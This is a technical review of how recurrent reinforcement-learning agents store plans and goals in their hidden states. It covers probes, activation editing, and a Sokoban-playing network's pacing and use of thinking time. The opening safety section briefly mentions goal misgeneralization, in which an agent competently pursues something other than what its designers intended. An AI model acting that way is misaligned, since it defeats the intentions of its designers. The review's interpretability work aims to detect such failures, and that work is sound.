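# Plans and goals in the hidden state of recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

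## What a recurrent agent carries from one moment to the next

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program, called the agent, so that its actions bring more reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and may receive a reward. Many agents are neural networks, and some of these networks are recurrent, which means that at every step they compute a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and use it as an input at the next step. Researchers have used hidden states to identify which task an agent faces and where a reward lies, and to predict what the agent will do dozens of steps later. They have also changed some agents' behaviour by editing the hidden state.

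Researchers study plans and goals in hidden states partly for safety reasons. An agent can competently pursue something other than what its designers wanted, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, argue that knowing how networks plan and represent their objective could help detect or correct this failure. But showing that a hidden state contains a goal is much harder than showing that it contains information, and the difficulty is mostly methodological.

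### The recurrent policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write a recurrent one in two lines, given here with x for the observation:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ; θ)

aₜ ~ π( · | xₜ, hₜ; θ)

The function f makes the new hidden state out of the old one and the current observation. The function π turns the observation and the hidden state into probabilities over actions, from which the agent draws its action aₜ. Both functions depend on θ, the weights, which training sets and which stay fixed while the agent acts. (Many networks update the state first and read the action off the new one. Nothing below turns on the order.)

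A plain recurrent network rewrites its whole state at each update, and it learns poorly when a fact matters only long after it appeared. Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, traces this to the error signals that training sends back through time, which tend to vanish or blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gets round the problem with a protected store, the cell state c:

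cₜ = Fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + Iₜ ∘ uₜ

hₜ = Gₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

Here u is the candidate new content and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. F, I and G are the forget, input and output gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. An entry of the cell state stays unchanged while its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. If its output gate is also near 0, almost none of the entry reaches the rest of the network, so an LSTM can hold a fact for a long time without any visible effect. In these equations h is only the LSTM's output, but we use "hidden state" to mean the output and the cell state together.

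Agents whose tasks are laid out on a grid can use a convolutional LSTM, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015) devised in *Convolutional LSTM Network* to forecast rain from radar maps. It keeps one state vector for each square of the grid and updates it from the inputs and earlier states of that square and its near neighbours. Researchers can therefore examine a square's vector to study what the network holds about that place. Information spreads by one neighbourhood per update, so a fact at one edge of the board takes several updates to reach the other unless the designers add a shortcut. The best-studied case, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, has 192 numbers in its state for each square.

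Training never specifies what any of these numbers should mean. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, called actor-critic, in which the network has two outputs. The actor gives the action probabilities, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. Training adjusts the weights to make an action more probable in similar circumstances when the rewards that follow it exceed the critic's estimate, and less probable when they fall short. It also moves the critic's estimate towards the rewards received. These corrections also run back through earlier updates of the hidden state (over 20 steps in the agent that Bush and colleagues trained), so they reinforce weights that stored something useful. The method is model-free if nobody supplies the agent with an explicit model of its environment or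 a planning procedure. Bakker saw a possible advantage in that, since the network may learn to work out hidden facts only as far as doing so increases its reward.

### A cue at one end of a corridor

Information that guides an action can come from the weights, the current observation or the hidden state. Willamette University's course page *Long Short-Term Memory* describes two of these as kinds of memory: the activations are short-term memory, and the weights, which change far more slowly, are long-term memory.

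Bakker's test task separates all three places. The agent starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a T-junction, with the goal out of sight in the north arm or the south arm. At the start it sees a "road sign", the code 011 or 110, which indicates the arm. Everywhere in the corridor it sees 101, and at the junction 010. A correct turn earns 4, a wrong turn costs 0.1, and either one ends the episode; standing still also costs 0.1. The goal's position is random from one episode to the next. Bakker trained an LSTM with three memory cells on corridors of 5 to 70 squares, ten runs at each length. All ten runs succeeded at every length up to 50, after which performance gradually declined. (The training method was a relative of actor-critic that learns only the values of actions.)

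Suppose that 011 means north. At the junction the agent sees 010 whichever way it should turn, and its weights are the same in every episode. If it still turns correctly each time, its hidden state must differ between north and south episodes, which requires only one bit. The weights hold much more, including that the agent should walk east, that 011 goes with north, and, in some form, that finding the goal is worth the walk.

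The hidden state contains the location of the target for this episode. The agent's tendency to head for targets at all is in the weights, and changing the one bit that stores the location would not change that tendency. Much of the disagreement over the later cases is similarly about whether the hidden state contains the agent's goal.

For most of the walk down the corridor, the stored bit makes no difference to what the agent does, because it goes east in any case. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, quantified this for agents that copy an expert. In one of their tasks, a robot sees two binary cues, one for how to grasp an object and one for where to place it, and then waits. The waiting action depends on neither cue, so it requires zero bits of information, but the robot must carry two bits until the grasp, one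 bit until the placement, and none afterwards. Their successful policies carried 2.00 bits through the first wait. They also found that such measurements can miss part of the memory. A readout from one network found only 1.06 of the required two bits, because a part of the state that they had not measured carried the rest. A robot can also store a cue outside its network, in its own posture, but the agent in Bakker's corridor cannot.

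### Four things a hidden state can contain

Halfway along the corridor, a number in the agent's hidden state might be high if the sign read 011 and low if it read 110. That number might be a *record of the past*, in this case what the sign read. It might be a *task belief*, an estimate of which kind of episode this is, such as "goal to the north, almost certainly". It might be part of a *plan*, a sequence of actions represented before the agent takes them, such as going east to the junction and then north. Or it might represent a *goal*, an outcome that the agent's actions serve and that stays the same when the plan for reaching it changes. In Bakker's maze all four vary together, so watching the agent there would not separate them.

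A richer task would distinguish a record from a belief, and a plan from a goal. If the agent passes three signs that are equally reliable but sometimes wrong, a record keeps the order in which they came, while a belief keeps only the resulting odds. Two signs for north and one for south therefore produce the same belief in any order. In another version of the task, a wall blocks the corridor and a side passage opens. An agent with only a plan then has a list of moves that fails, whereas an agent with a goal and some way of finding routes takes the passage to the same arm.

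In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks on mazes and other tasks. At each step they computed the correct belief, which is the probability of each state of the environment given everything the agent had seen and done. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the hidden state, a measure of how much either reveals about the other. It rose as the networks learned the task, but fell for variables that made no difference to good play. One would expect this of a network that keeps useful information and discards the rest, though the measure cannot show whether the network acts on what it keeps.

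### Reading the state

The standard tool for reading a hidden state is the linear probe. A researcher runs the agent, saves its activations, labels each moment with some fact (the goal is north, the next push is to the left), and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the activations. The probe has a vector wₖ for each possible label k, and it predicts the label with the highest score wₖ · g, where g is the vector of activations. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the label itself from other information in the activations.

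For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw observation, to measure how much of the answer is already visible on the board. The probes predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off each square. For most squares the correct label is "never", so a probe can reach high accuracy by giving that label almost everywhere. Macro F1 corrects for this by computing an F1 score for each label and averaging the scores, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of squares given a label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of squares deserving the label that receive it. The baseline probe that saw a single square had an F1 of 0.96 on "never", because it applied that label to nearly every square, and zero on up, down and left. Its macro F1 comes to about 0.25.

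An untrained network is another useful baseline, because a probe can recover some information about the inputs even from a large random network. Li and colleagues used a strict version when comparing the geometry of an agent's hidden states with the geometry of the paths it walked. They adjusted the states of a network with random weights so that each state produced exactly the action the trained agent took. The match with behaviour collapsed after three dimensions in this network but stayed strong for more than ten in the trained agent, so neither network size nor producing the right actions explains the trained agent's match.

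Passing these comparisons shows that the information is in the state. It does not show that the network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give one reason, and it is simple arithmetic. Break the activations down into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a least-squares probe places on one of them is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the fact in question, σ² is the variance along the direction, n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations barely move gets an enormous weight as soon as it has a slight, perhaps accidental, covariance with the fact. In a small transformer (a network without a recurrent state) the probe without a penalty read the target with an error some forty times smaller than a penalized probe. When the researchers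 edited the activations along the directions each probe had found, the ranking reversed: the output missed its predicted value by about a hundred times more with the better reader. Both groups that probed the Sokoban agent penalized large weights.

Well-fitted probes can have the same problem. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a recurrent network trained on solved puzzles rather than by reward. Probes read facts such as broken Sudoku constraints from its state with roughly 90% accuracy, yet deleting the directions they had found did no more harm than deleting random ones. The state as a whole mattered a great deal, since blanking its main component at every step cut accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3%. Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image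 networks that count objects, changing certain activations flipped the count although probes found little there. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. Similarly, the cue could remain readable in the cell state of Bakker's agent after its turn, when the agent no longer needs it.

### Changing the state

Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires intervening on the network. The crudest intervention is ablation, which blanks or scrambles part of the state. If performance drops, the network needed something there, but almost any damage to a network hurts performance, so the drop means little without a control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed every direction from which a linear probe could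 recover a property and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. They concluded that how well a probe recovers a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

Activation editing asks for more, because it predicts a particular new behaviour. Bush and colleagues simply add a probe's vector for the desired label to the state at one square. Taufeeque and colleagues compute the smallest change that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level α:

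h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

with p the probe's vector. If α is too low nothing happens, and if it is too high the agent acts at random. They then count how often the agent does what the edit calls for. A probe for which way a box would move had an F1 of 86.4 out of 100, and edits along it worked 49.3% of the time on average. A probe for which box the agent would move next had a respectable F1 of 74.2, but edits along it worked only 5.5% of the time. From the probe scores alone nobody would have guessed at such a gap. The low figure does not prove that the network ignores the information, though. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, and they point out that the rest of the state still contradicted the edit.

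A researcher can also move a whole hidden state from one run into another, without using a probe. In the corridor, one would stop a 011 run and a 110 run halfway, swap their states and see whether each agent now turns the way the other would have. Li and colleagues did something close to this with agents that learn their way around a new maze over repeated attempts. An agent starting afresh typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good path, but only about 50 when given the hidden state of an agent that had already settled in that maze. The speed-up remained when they randomized all dimensions except those that matched the geometry of the paths, and disappeared when they randomized the matching dimensions instead. The hidden state therefore carries what the agent learned about the maze, but we cannot tell from the transplant alone whether that is the location of the goal, a route to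 it or a habit of turning left.

### Plans, search and planning

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say a network *causally represents* its plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model can predict the action the agent will take in a hypothetical future state of the environment, given that state and the network's present state. Second, changing the network's state changes the agent's later actions in the way the simple model predicts. They define search separately, as a process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

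Bakker's corridor agent arguably has a plan under these definitions, even though its task doesn't require it to weigh one course of action against another. Its stored bit predicts which way it would turn if it were at the junction, and flipping the bit should flip the turn.

For Bush and colleagues, planning requires more. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers had usually reserved the word for agents that consult an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences, because the older requirement would rule out planning in model-free agents by definition. Probes can provide evidence that an agent forms plans, and edits can provide evidence that those plans guide its actions. Evaluation is the hardest to establish, because the evidence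 has to show that the network drops or improves a plan because of where it would lead. Evaluation also requires a standard for judging which outcomes are better, and neither set of definitions places that standard in the hidden state. The standard may lie entirely in the weights and stay the same in every episode, while the hidden state holds only the plans being ranked.

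## The Sokoban agent and its use of thinking time

The agent in Bakker's corridor needed a hidden state because the road sign was out of sight by the time the agent had to act on it. A Sokoban agent, by contrast, sees the whole board at every step, so with unlimited computation it could choose the best move from the current observation alone. If it still plays better with a hidden state, that state probably carries forward the results of earlier computation, and a plan is the obvious candidate.

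### The game and its levels

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of walls and floor and tries to get every box onto a target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner without a target can never be moved out, so the level becomes unsolvable, although the game continues. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) notes that Culberson proved Sokoban PSPACE-complete in 1997. This means that, for boards of any size, it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

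Most of the agents below play the Boxoban levels, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) generated and released in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Each level is a 10×10 grid with a border of walls around an 8×8 playing area, and has four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 per step in the original work, and 0.1 in the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues. An episode lasts at most 120 steps. The aim is the same in every level and the targets are always in view, so the hidden state does not need to store either.

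Guez and colleagues sorted the levels by which of their own agents failed to solve them. The *unfiltered* set, with 900,000 training levels, is mostly easy. *Medium* levels are those that a weak agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and *hard* levels are those that a stronger agent failed to solve in ten attempts.

### The network

Guez and colleagues called their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(D,N) has D convolutional LSTM layers and runs all of them N times before each move. One run through the layers is a tick. A move goes like this:

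1. An encoder made of convolutional layers turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, i, with one vector per square.
2. The first LSTM layer updates its state from i, from its own previous state, and from the output of the *last* layer at the previous tick. This top-down connection lets later layers influence earlier ones.
3. Each further layer does the same, but takes the output of the layer below it in place of the top-down input.
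4. Every layer also receives a summary of its own previous output. The network takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, combines them linearly and copies the result to every square. Guez and colleagues call this pool-and-inject. It is a shortcut that lets information cross the board at once.
5. The network repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has completed N ticks, with the same i and the same weights each time.
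6. The output head joins the last layer's output to i through a skip connection, flattens the grid into one long vector and passes it through 256 units. From these come the action probabilities and the critic's estimate of future reward.

Writing s for the cell states and outputs of all the layers together, and f for one tick, the recurrent part of DRC(3,3) is

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

This makes nine layer updates per move. Each convolution reaches one square in every direction, so without pool-and-inject a signal can travel about nine squares through these layers between moves. A route that winds around walls can easily be longer than that.

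The formula also shows that the recurrent layers carry their state from one move to the next just as they do between ticks within a move. The only difference is that the board may have changed. If it has not, an extra time step gives the agent three more ticks on the same problem.

Most details of the design did not matter much. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up equally good, and without the top-down connection it ended up slightly worse. Repeating the layers over several ticks was not essential either. On medium levels, DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and a single tick, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but overtook it, solving 94% of levels after a billion training steps, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

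### Planning judged by behaviour

Guez and colleagues, like Bush and colleagues after them, did not want to reserve the word "planning" for agents with an explicit model. They argued that doing so would exclude a network trained to imitate such an agent almost perfectly. They proposed to judge by behaviour instead, and said that a planning agent should cope with new situations drawn from a vast range of possible ones, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

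After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, solved 96%. An agent that rolled a built-in model of the game forward before acting solved 84%, and an ordinary LSTM, with no grid in its state, solved 74%. The DRC also handled levels with more boxes than it had seen in training. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance, while the smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

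To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained the networks on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. The larger network memorized less, which is surprising at first. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign that DRC(3,3) had learned a procedure.

To test the third property, they forced trained networks to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Success on medium levels rose by about 5%, but the flat LSTM did not improve.

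They picked out the medium levels with a weak agent, which their appendix describes as a DRC(1,1) whose hidden state they reset at every time step. This agent had one recurrent layer, one tick per move and no memory between moves, yet it solved about 95% of the easy levels. Most unfiltered levels evidently do not require an agent to carry anything from one move to the next, so a 99% success rate on them is poor evidence for a stored plan. The benefit from extra thinking time is better evidence, because idle steps can only help a network that keeps something from them. Extra thinking time also helped on the medium levels, which were chosen because the memoryless agent had failed them.

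### What extra thinking changes

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for two billion steps. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Their ResNet, which had more than twice as many parameters, solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

In a thinking step, the agent receives the same observation again and the environment ignores its action. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Additional steps brought no further improvement, and performance dropped slightly beyond sixteen.

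Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking time as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million training steps, under 4% of the run. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that it shrank because the network was getting better at choosing when to take time by itself.

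*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines how thinking time changed the agent's play on levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without thinking, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, the agent without thinking time began by pushing one box a square to the right, and when it later pushed a second box onto its target, that box cut off a third. After thinking, it placed the second box first and left room for the others. The paper reports that thinking delayed the first three boxes on these levels. The fourth reached its target sooner, which is expected because the agent never finished these levels without thinking.

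So thinking mostly prevents greedy pushes, which earn an immediate reward of 1 but may lose the agent the reward of 10 for finishing the level. It helps more on levels with long solutions, but it does not always help. In another level, the agent solved the puzzle with or without thinking, but took a longer route after thinking because it began with a box that forced it to double back.

If the network searched like A*, a standard search algorithm, it might need more thinking steps where A* has to examine more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the number of steps and the number of positions. This is evidence against the network doing the same search as A*, but a network that searched with different rules of thumb could also produce a weak correlation.

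### Pacing

Without any forced thinking, the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. It returns to where it began without touching a box, and loses 0.1 reward for every step. After merging overlapping cycles, they counted 13,702 on the medium validation levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They hypothesize that training rewards pacing because it gives the network more ticks before the agent does anything irreversible.

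To test this, they forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent think in place for N steps whenever it was about to begin a cycle of length N. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels. This suggests that the cycles helped mainly by giving the agent more time. Probes that read its intended box moves support this, since their predictions improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

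The most direct test was to retrain the agent with the option of standing still. In the original game it could only move, so it had to walk in a circle to wait. Taufeeque and colleagues added a no-op, an action that does nothing, with a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The agent used the no-op more often when its penalty was lower, but the total number of steps spent on cycles, including standing still, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. That total should have risen if the lower penalty had just made idleness more attractive. Success rates ranged from 70% down to 60% across these agents, so the retraining changed more than how they waited.

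Some cycles are probably changes of direction. In a hand-made level with one box and two equally good routes to it, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. DRC(1,1) also paces, but forced thinking removed only about 60% of its early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that more of its cycles are accidental.

They call most of the cycles deliberate, but the experiments can be explained if training simply made early pushes less likely when the network's computation had not yet settled, leaving harmless steps as the alternative. The agent may not represent that it is waiting. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle had an F1 of only 31 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for always answering "yes".

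### Why reward can favour doing nothing

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains when training should keep steps that leave the board unchanged, even though each costs 0.1. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, in which an action changes the state s of the environment and brings a reward r. The extended model, called a thought MDP, adds a thought state τ and a set of thought actions. A thought action c changes τ to some τ′, leaves the environment unchanged and earns no reward. The agent's choice at each step depends on both s and τ.

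Let v(s, τ) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it continues with its present policy, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The two kinds of action are then worth

ordinary action a: r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′, τ)]

thought action c: γ · v(s, τ′)

Suppose the agent currently acts straight away in this situation, and a policy improvement replaces the action with a thought. The thought must have been worth more than every ordinary action, including the one it replaced, which was worth v(s, τ). So γ · v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ), and since γ is below 1, v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ). A thought therefore increases expected reward only if the agent acts better after it, by enough to make up for the delay. The agent should stop thinking when another step no longer gains that much.

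The DRC's hidden state can play the part of τ, and a cycle that ends where it began acts as a thought. With the replication's numbers (γ = 0.97 and 0.1 per step), a step out and a step back pay off if

−0.1 − 0.97 · 0.1 + 0.97² · v′ > v

An agent that expects a return of 5 gains from this two-step cycle if it expects more than about 5.52 afterwards. Such an improvement is plausible because one bad push can lose the reward of 10 for finishing. The forced thinking steps measure the difference between v′ and v almost directly. After them, the agent faces the same board with the same weights but a different hidden state, and it solves more levels.

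The thought MDP does not describe the DRC perfectly. In a thought MDP, an ordinary action leaves the thought state unchanged, whereas the DRC updates its hidden state at every step, whether or not the agent is making progress on the puzzle. Hanna and Corrado also assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think merely to delay a penalty. Sokoban violates this assumption, but it penalizes every step equally, so the agent cannot avoid the penalty by pacing in circles.

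Another difficulty is their proof that the best policy never thinks, because whatever an agent would do after thinking, it could do at once without the delay. In their example, an agent walks along a row of ten squares, and its initial policy heads away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. Training first teaches the agent to switch thought states and then walk. Later it learns to walk the right way in either thought state, and it stops thinking. On this account, pacing should disappear with training, yet the Sokoban agent still paced after two billion steps.

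The proof assumes that the agent can compute the best action immediately. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* and prove that for some tasks a policy with more computation per decision does arbitrarily better than any policy with less, even with no pre-training and only one task to learn. A DRC(3,3) performs nine layer updates per move. If a level needs more than that, no choice of weights will give the right first push immediately, and the network's best achievable policy can include a few wasted steps.

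### A stored plan or more passes

Forced thinking shows that the DRC's hidden state accumulates useful information, since a memoryless network would give the same answer however often it saw the same board. Bush and colleagues ask whether this information is a plan, or whether the agent has only complicated learned heuristics. If it is a plan, the state contains a sequence of future pushes, which extra ticks lengthen and correct. If the agent has only heuristics, the state might contain no more than a half-finished calculation of the next move. For instance, information that a box blocks a corridor may have to spread across the board square by square before the network can distinguish a good push from a bad one. Such an agent would pace, avoid greedy pushes and gain from thinking steps, as a planner would.

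Extra passes can help even a network that remembers nothing between moves. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, built a Boxoban player that starts afresh at every move and passes its working representation through the same block up to sixteen times, until its action probabilities stop changing. Versions limited to four or eight passes did substantially worse. In the levels it solved, the player used about six passes when one push remained and more than ten when nineteen remained, but there was no meaningful relation between passes and remaining pushes in the levels it failed.

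The timing of pacing also has a parallel in networks without memory. Ghugare and colleagues trained memoryless agents to carry boxes to targets on a grid, and calculated how much an agent loses if it temporarily makes one pass per decision instead of its usual five. The loss peaked in the first half of the episode, when the right action was hardest to find and most important. An agent could therefore benefit from extra thinking time early in a level even if it kept no plan afterwards.

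There is better evidence that carrying the state forward is useful in itself. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with and without a state carried between moves, using about the same amount of computation per move for both. The agents that carried a state did better at every computation budget. They also stopped benefiting from extra layers at two to four, whereas the agents without a carried state were still improving at sixteen under the largest budget. Part of the advantage might come from the LSTM's memory cells, which are of little use to a network that carries no state between moves, but a simpler design without such cells showed the same pattern for depth. Since the board is fully visible, the most likely explanation is that these agents reuse work from earlier moves. That work could be either a plan or a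 partial evaluation of the board.

A network can also form a plan without storing it. Taufeeque and colleagues could read long-range box movements from their ResNet, which has no memory and so must work them out again at every move. To show that the DRC stores a plan, researchers have to read the later pushes from its hidden state, follow them from one move to the next, and redirect the boxes by editing how the hidden state represents those pushes.

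## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plan with probes

Two groups have used probes to read future pushes from a DRC's hidden state, and have redirected boxes by editing that state. Bush and colleagues tested their edits on small hand-made levels and drew pictures of the plan as it formed. Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on the hard Boxoban levels. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers. Both groups concluded that the hidden state contains a plan that guides the agent, but they disagree about how the network arrives at it.

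### A map of future moves

In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends only on the squares around it. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, stored at the matching positions of the hidden state. They looked for two such facts:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will step onto the square the next time it does so.
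- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will push a box off the square the next time it does so.

Each has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and "never", which means not again in this episode. The labels depend on what this agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

Their agent was a DRC(3,3) trained for 250 million steps, which solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Each layer's cell state has 32 numbers per square. A one-square probe multiplies these by one vector for each of the five labels, so it has only 160 parameters, and the same probe serves every square of the board. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five labels gives these macro F1 values:

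| What the probe sees at one square | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Cell state, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Cell state, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Cell state, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The raw contents of one square are a weak baseline because they don't show whether there is a box three squares away. So the researchers also trained probes on 3×3 patches. For box pushes, this raised the baseline from 0.25 to 0.52 but the second-layer probe only from 0.93 to 0.95, so most of the layer's information about a square's future is located at that square.

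They also tested whether the hidden state instead contains a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a layer's cell state for the whole board to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes, but did only a little better than probes on the raw observation. So the plan is evidently more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

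Such a map shows only part of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their own box probe leaves out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will walk between them. The order is important because, without thinking time, the agent typically makes the mistake of placing the first box too early.

### How the arrows spread

If extra ticks improve a stored plan, the probes' predictions should get better while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over the ticks for both kinds of arrow, in all three layers. They treat this score as a measure of plan quality, but it measures how well the arrows match what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. The agent also solves more levels after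 waiting, which suggests that the plans improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in their agent, and the chains of arrows leading away from the boxes grew longer.

In the pictures of some hand-made levels, a chain of arrows began at a box and lengthened towards a target. In others, it began at a target and lengthened backwards until it reached a box or met a chain coming the other way. Several chains often grew during a single tick, which is easy for a convolutional network because it applies the same operation to every square at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends is often efficient because two short searches can meet in the middle, and in Sokoban the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

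The agent also abandoned some chains. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. That was the shortest route, but the box would have plugged the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows led from two boxes to the same target for three ticks. Then one chain switched to a different target, which left the first target for the other box, which could go nowhere else. Bush and colleagues take cases like these as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

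Bush and colleagues also altered levels during play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five examples shown. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three examples and stayed on the old route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop revising them. In levels from which they had removed the agent, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels the arrows later faded.

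These are selected examples, five for each pattern, in levels designed to make the patterns visible. A more systematic test used levels with a corridor. One target is at the mouth of the corridor with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target gives an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. To avoid this mistake, the network has to take account of the far end. If it builds routes square by square, it should need more thinking steps when the corridor is longer. As expected, the agent solved at least half of the levels with no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two steps to do so for 10 squares and three for 14.

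In the five examples with the longest corridors, the arrows show that the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far end, and that the planned push at the entrance changed once the path had reached it. This helps to rule out a cruder signal travelling along the corridor, such as one marking that something was left to do there, which would produce the same delays.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

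To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for a label k to the cell state g at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding wₖ to the cell state g raises the probe's score for label k by ‖wₖ‖², because wₖ · (g + wₖ) = wₖ · g + ‖wₖ‖². This changes the agent's behavior only if the rest of the network also uses that direction in the cell state.

The experiments used two kinds of level, each with a short and a long way of doing the same thing. In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, which the agent can reach by a short or a long route. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and a fourth can be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. There were 25 designs of each kind, and rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

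In each edit, the researchers added the vector for "never" on the squares of the short route at every time step. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, stopping once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

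| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on agent routes, though their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Perhaps almost any strange activity along the short path can make the agent avoid it. Dropping the "never" edits also reduced success much more for agent routes than for box routes, so much of the effect on agent routes came from closing the short path. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, since random vectors hardly ever produced the long route.

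An edit counted as successful only if the agent finished the level, so successful edits changed the agent's route but not its goal. We would expect this if the hidden state holds a plan and the weights determine the plan's goal.

Bush and colleagues also found an edit that improves the agent's play, which damage is unlikely to explain. The earlier edits all made the agent do something worse, so they could have worked by damaging good play. For the new experiment, Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent solves without thinking time. They then added one arrow, at the target in the corridor's mouth, for the agent's own step into the corridor. With this edit the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed, as if it had had time to think.

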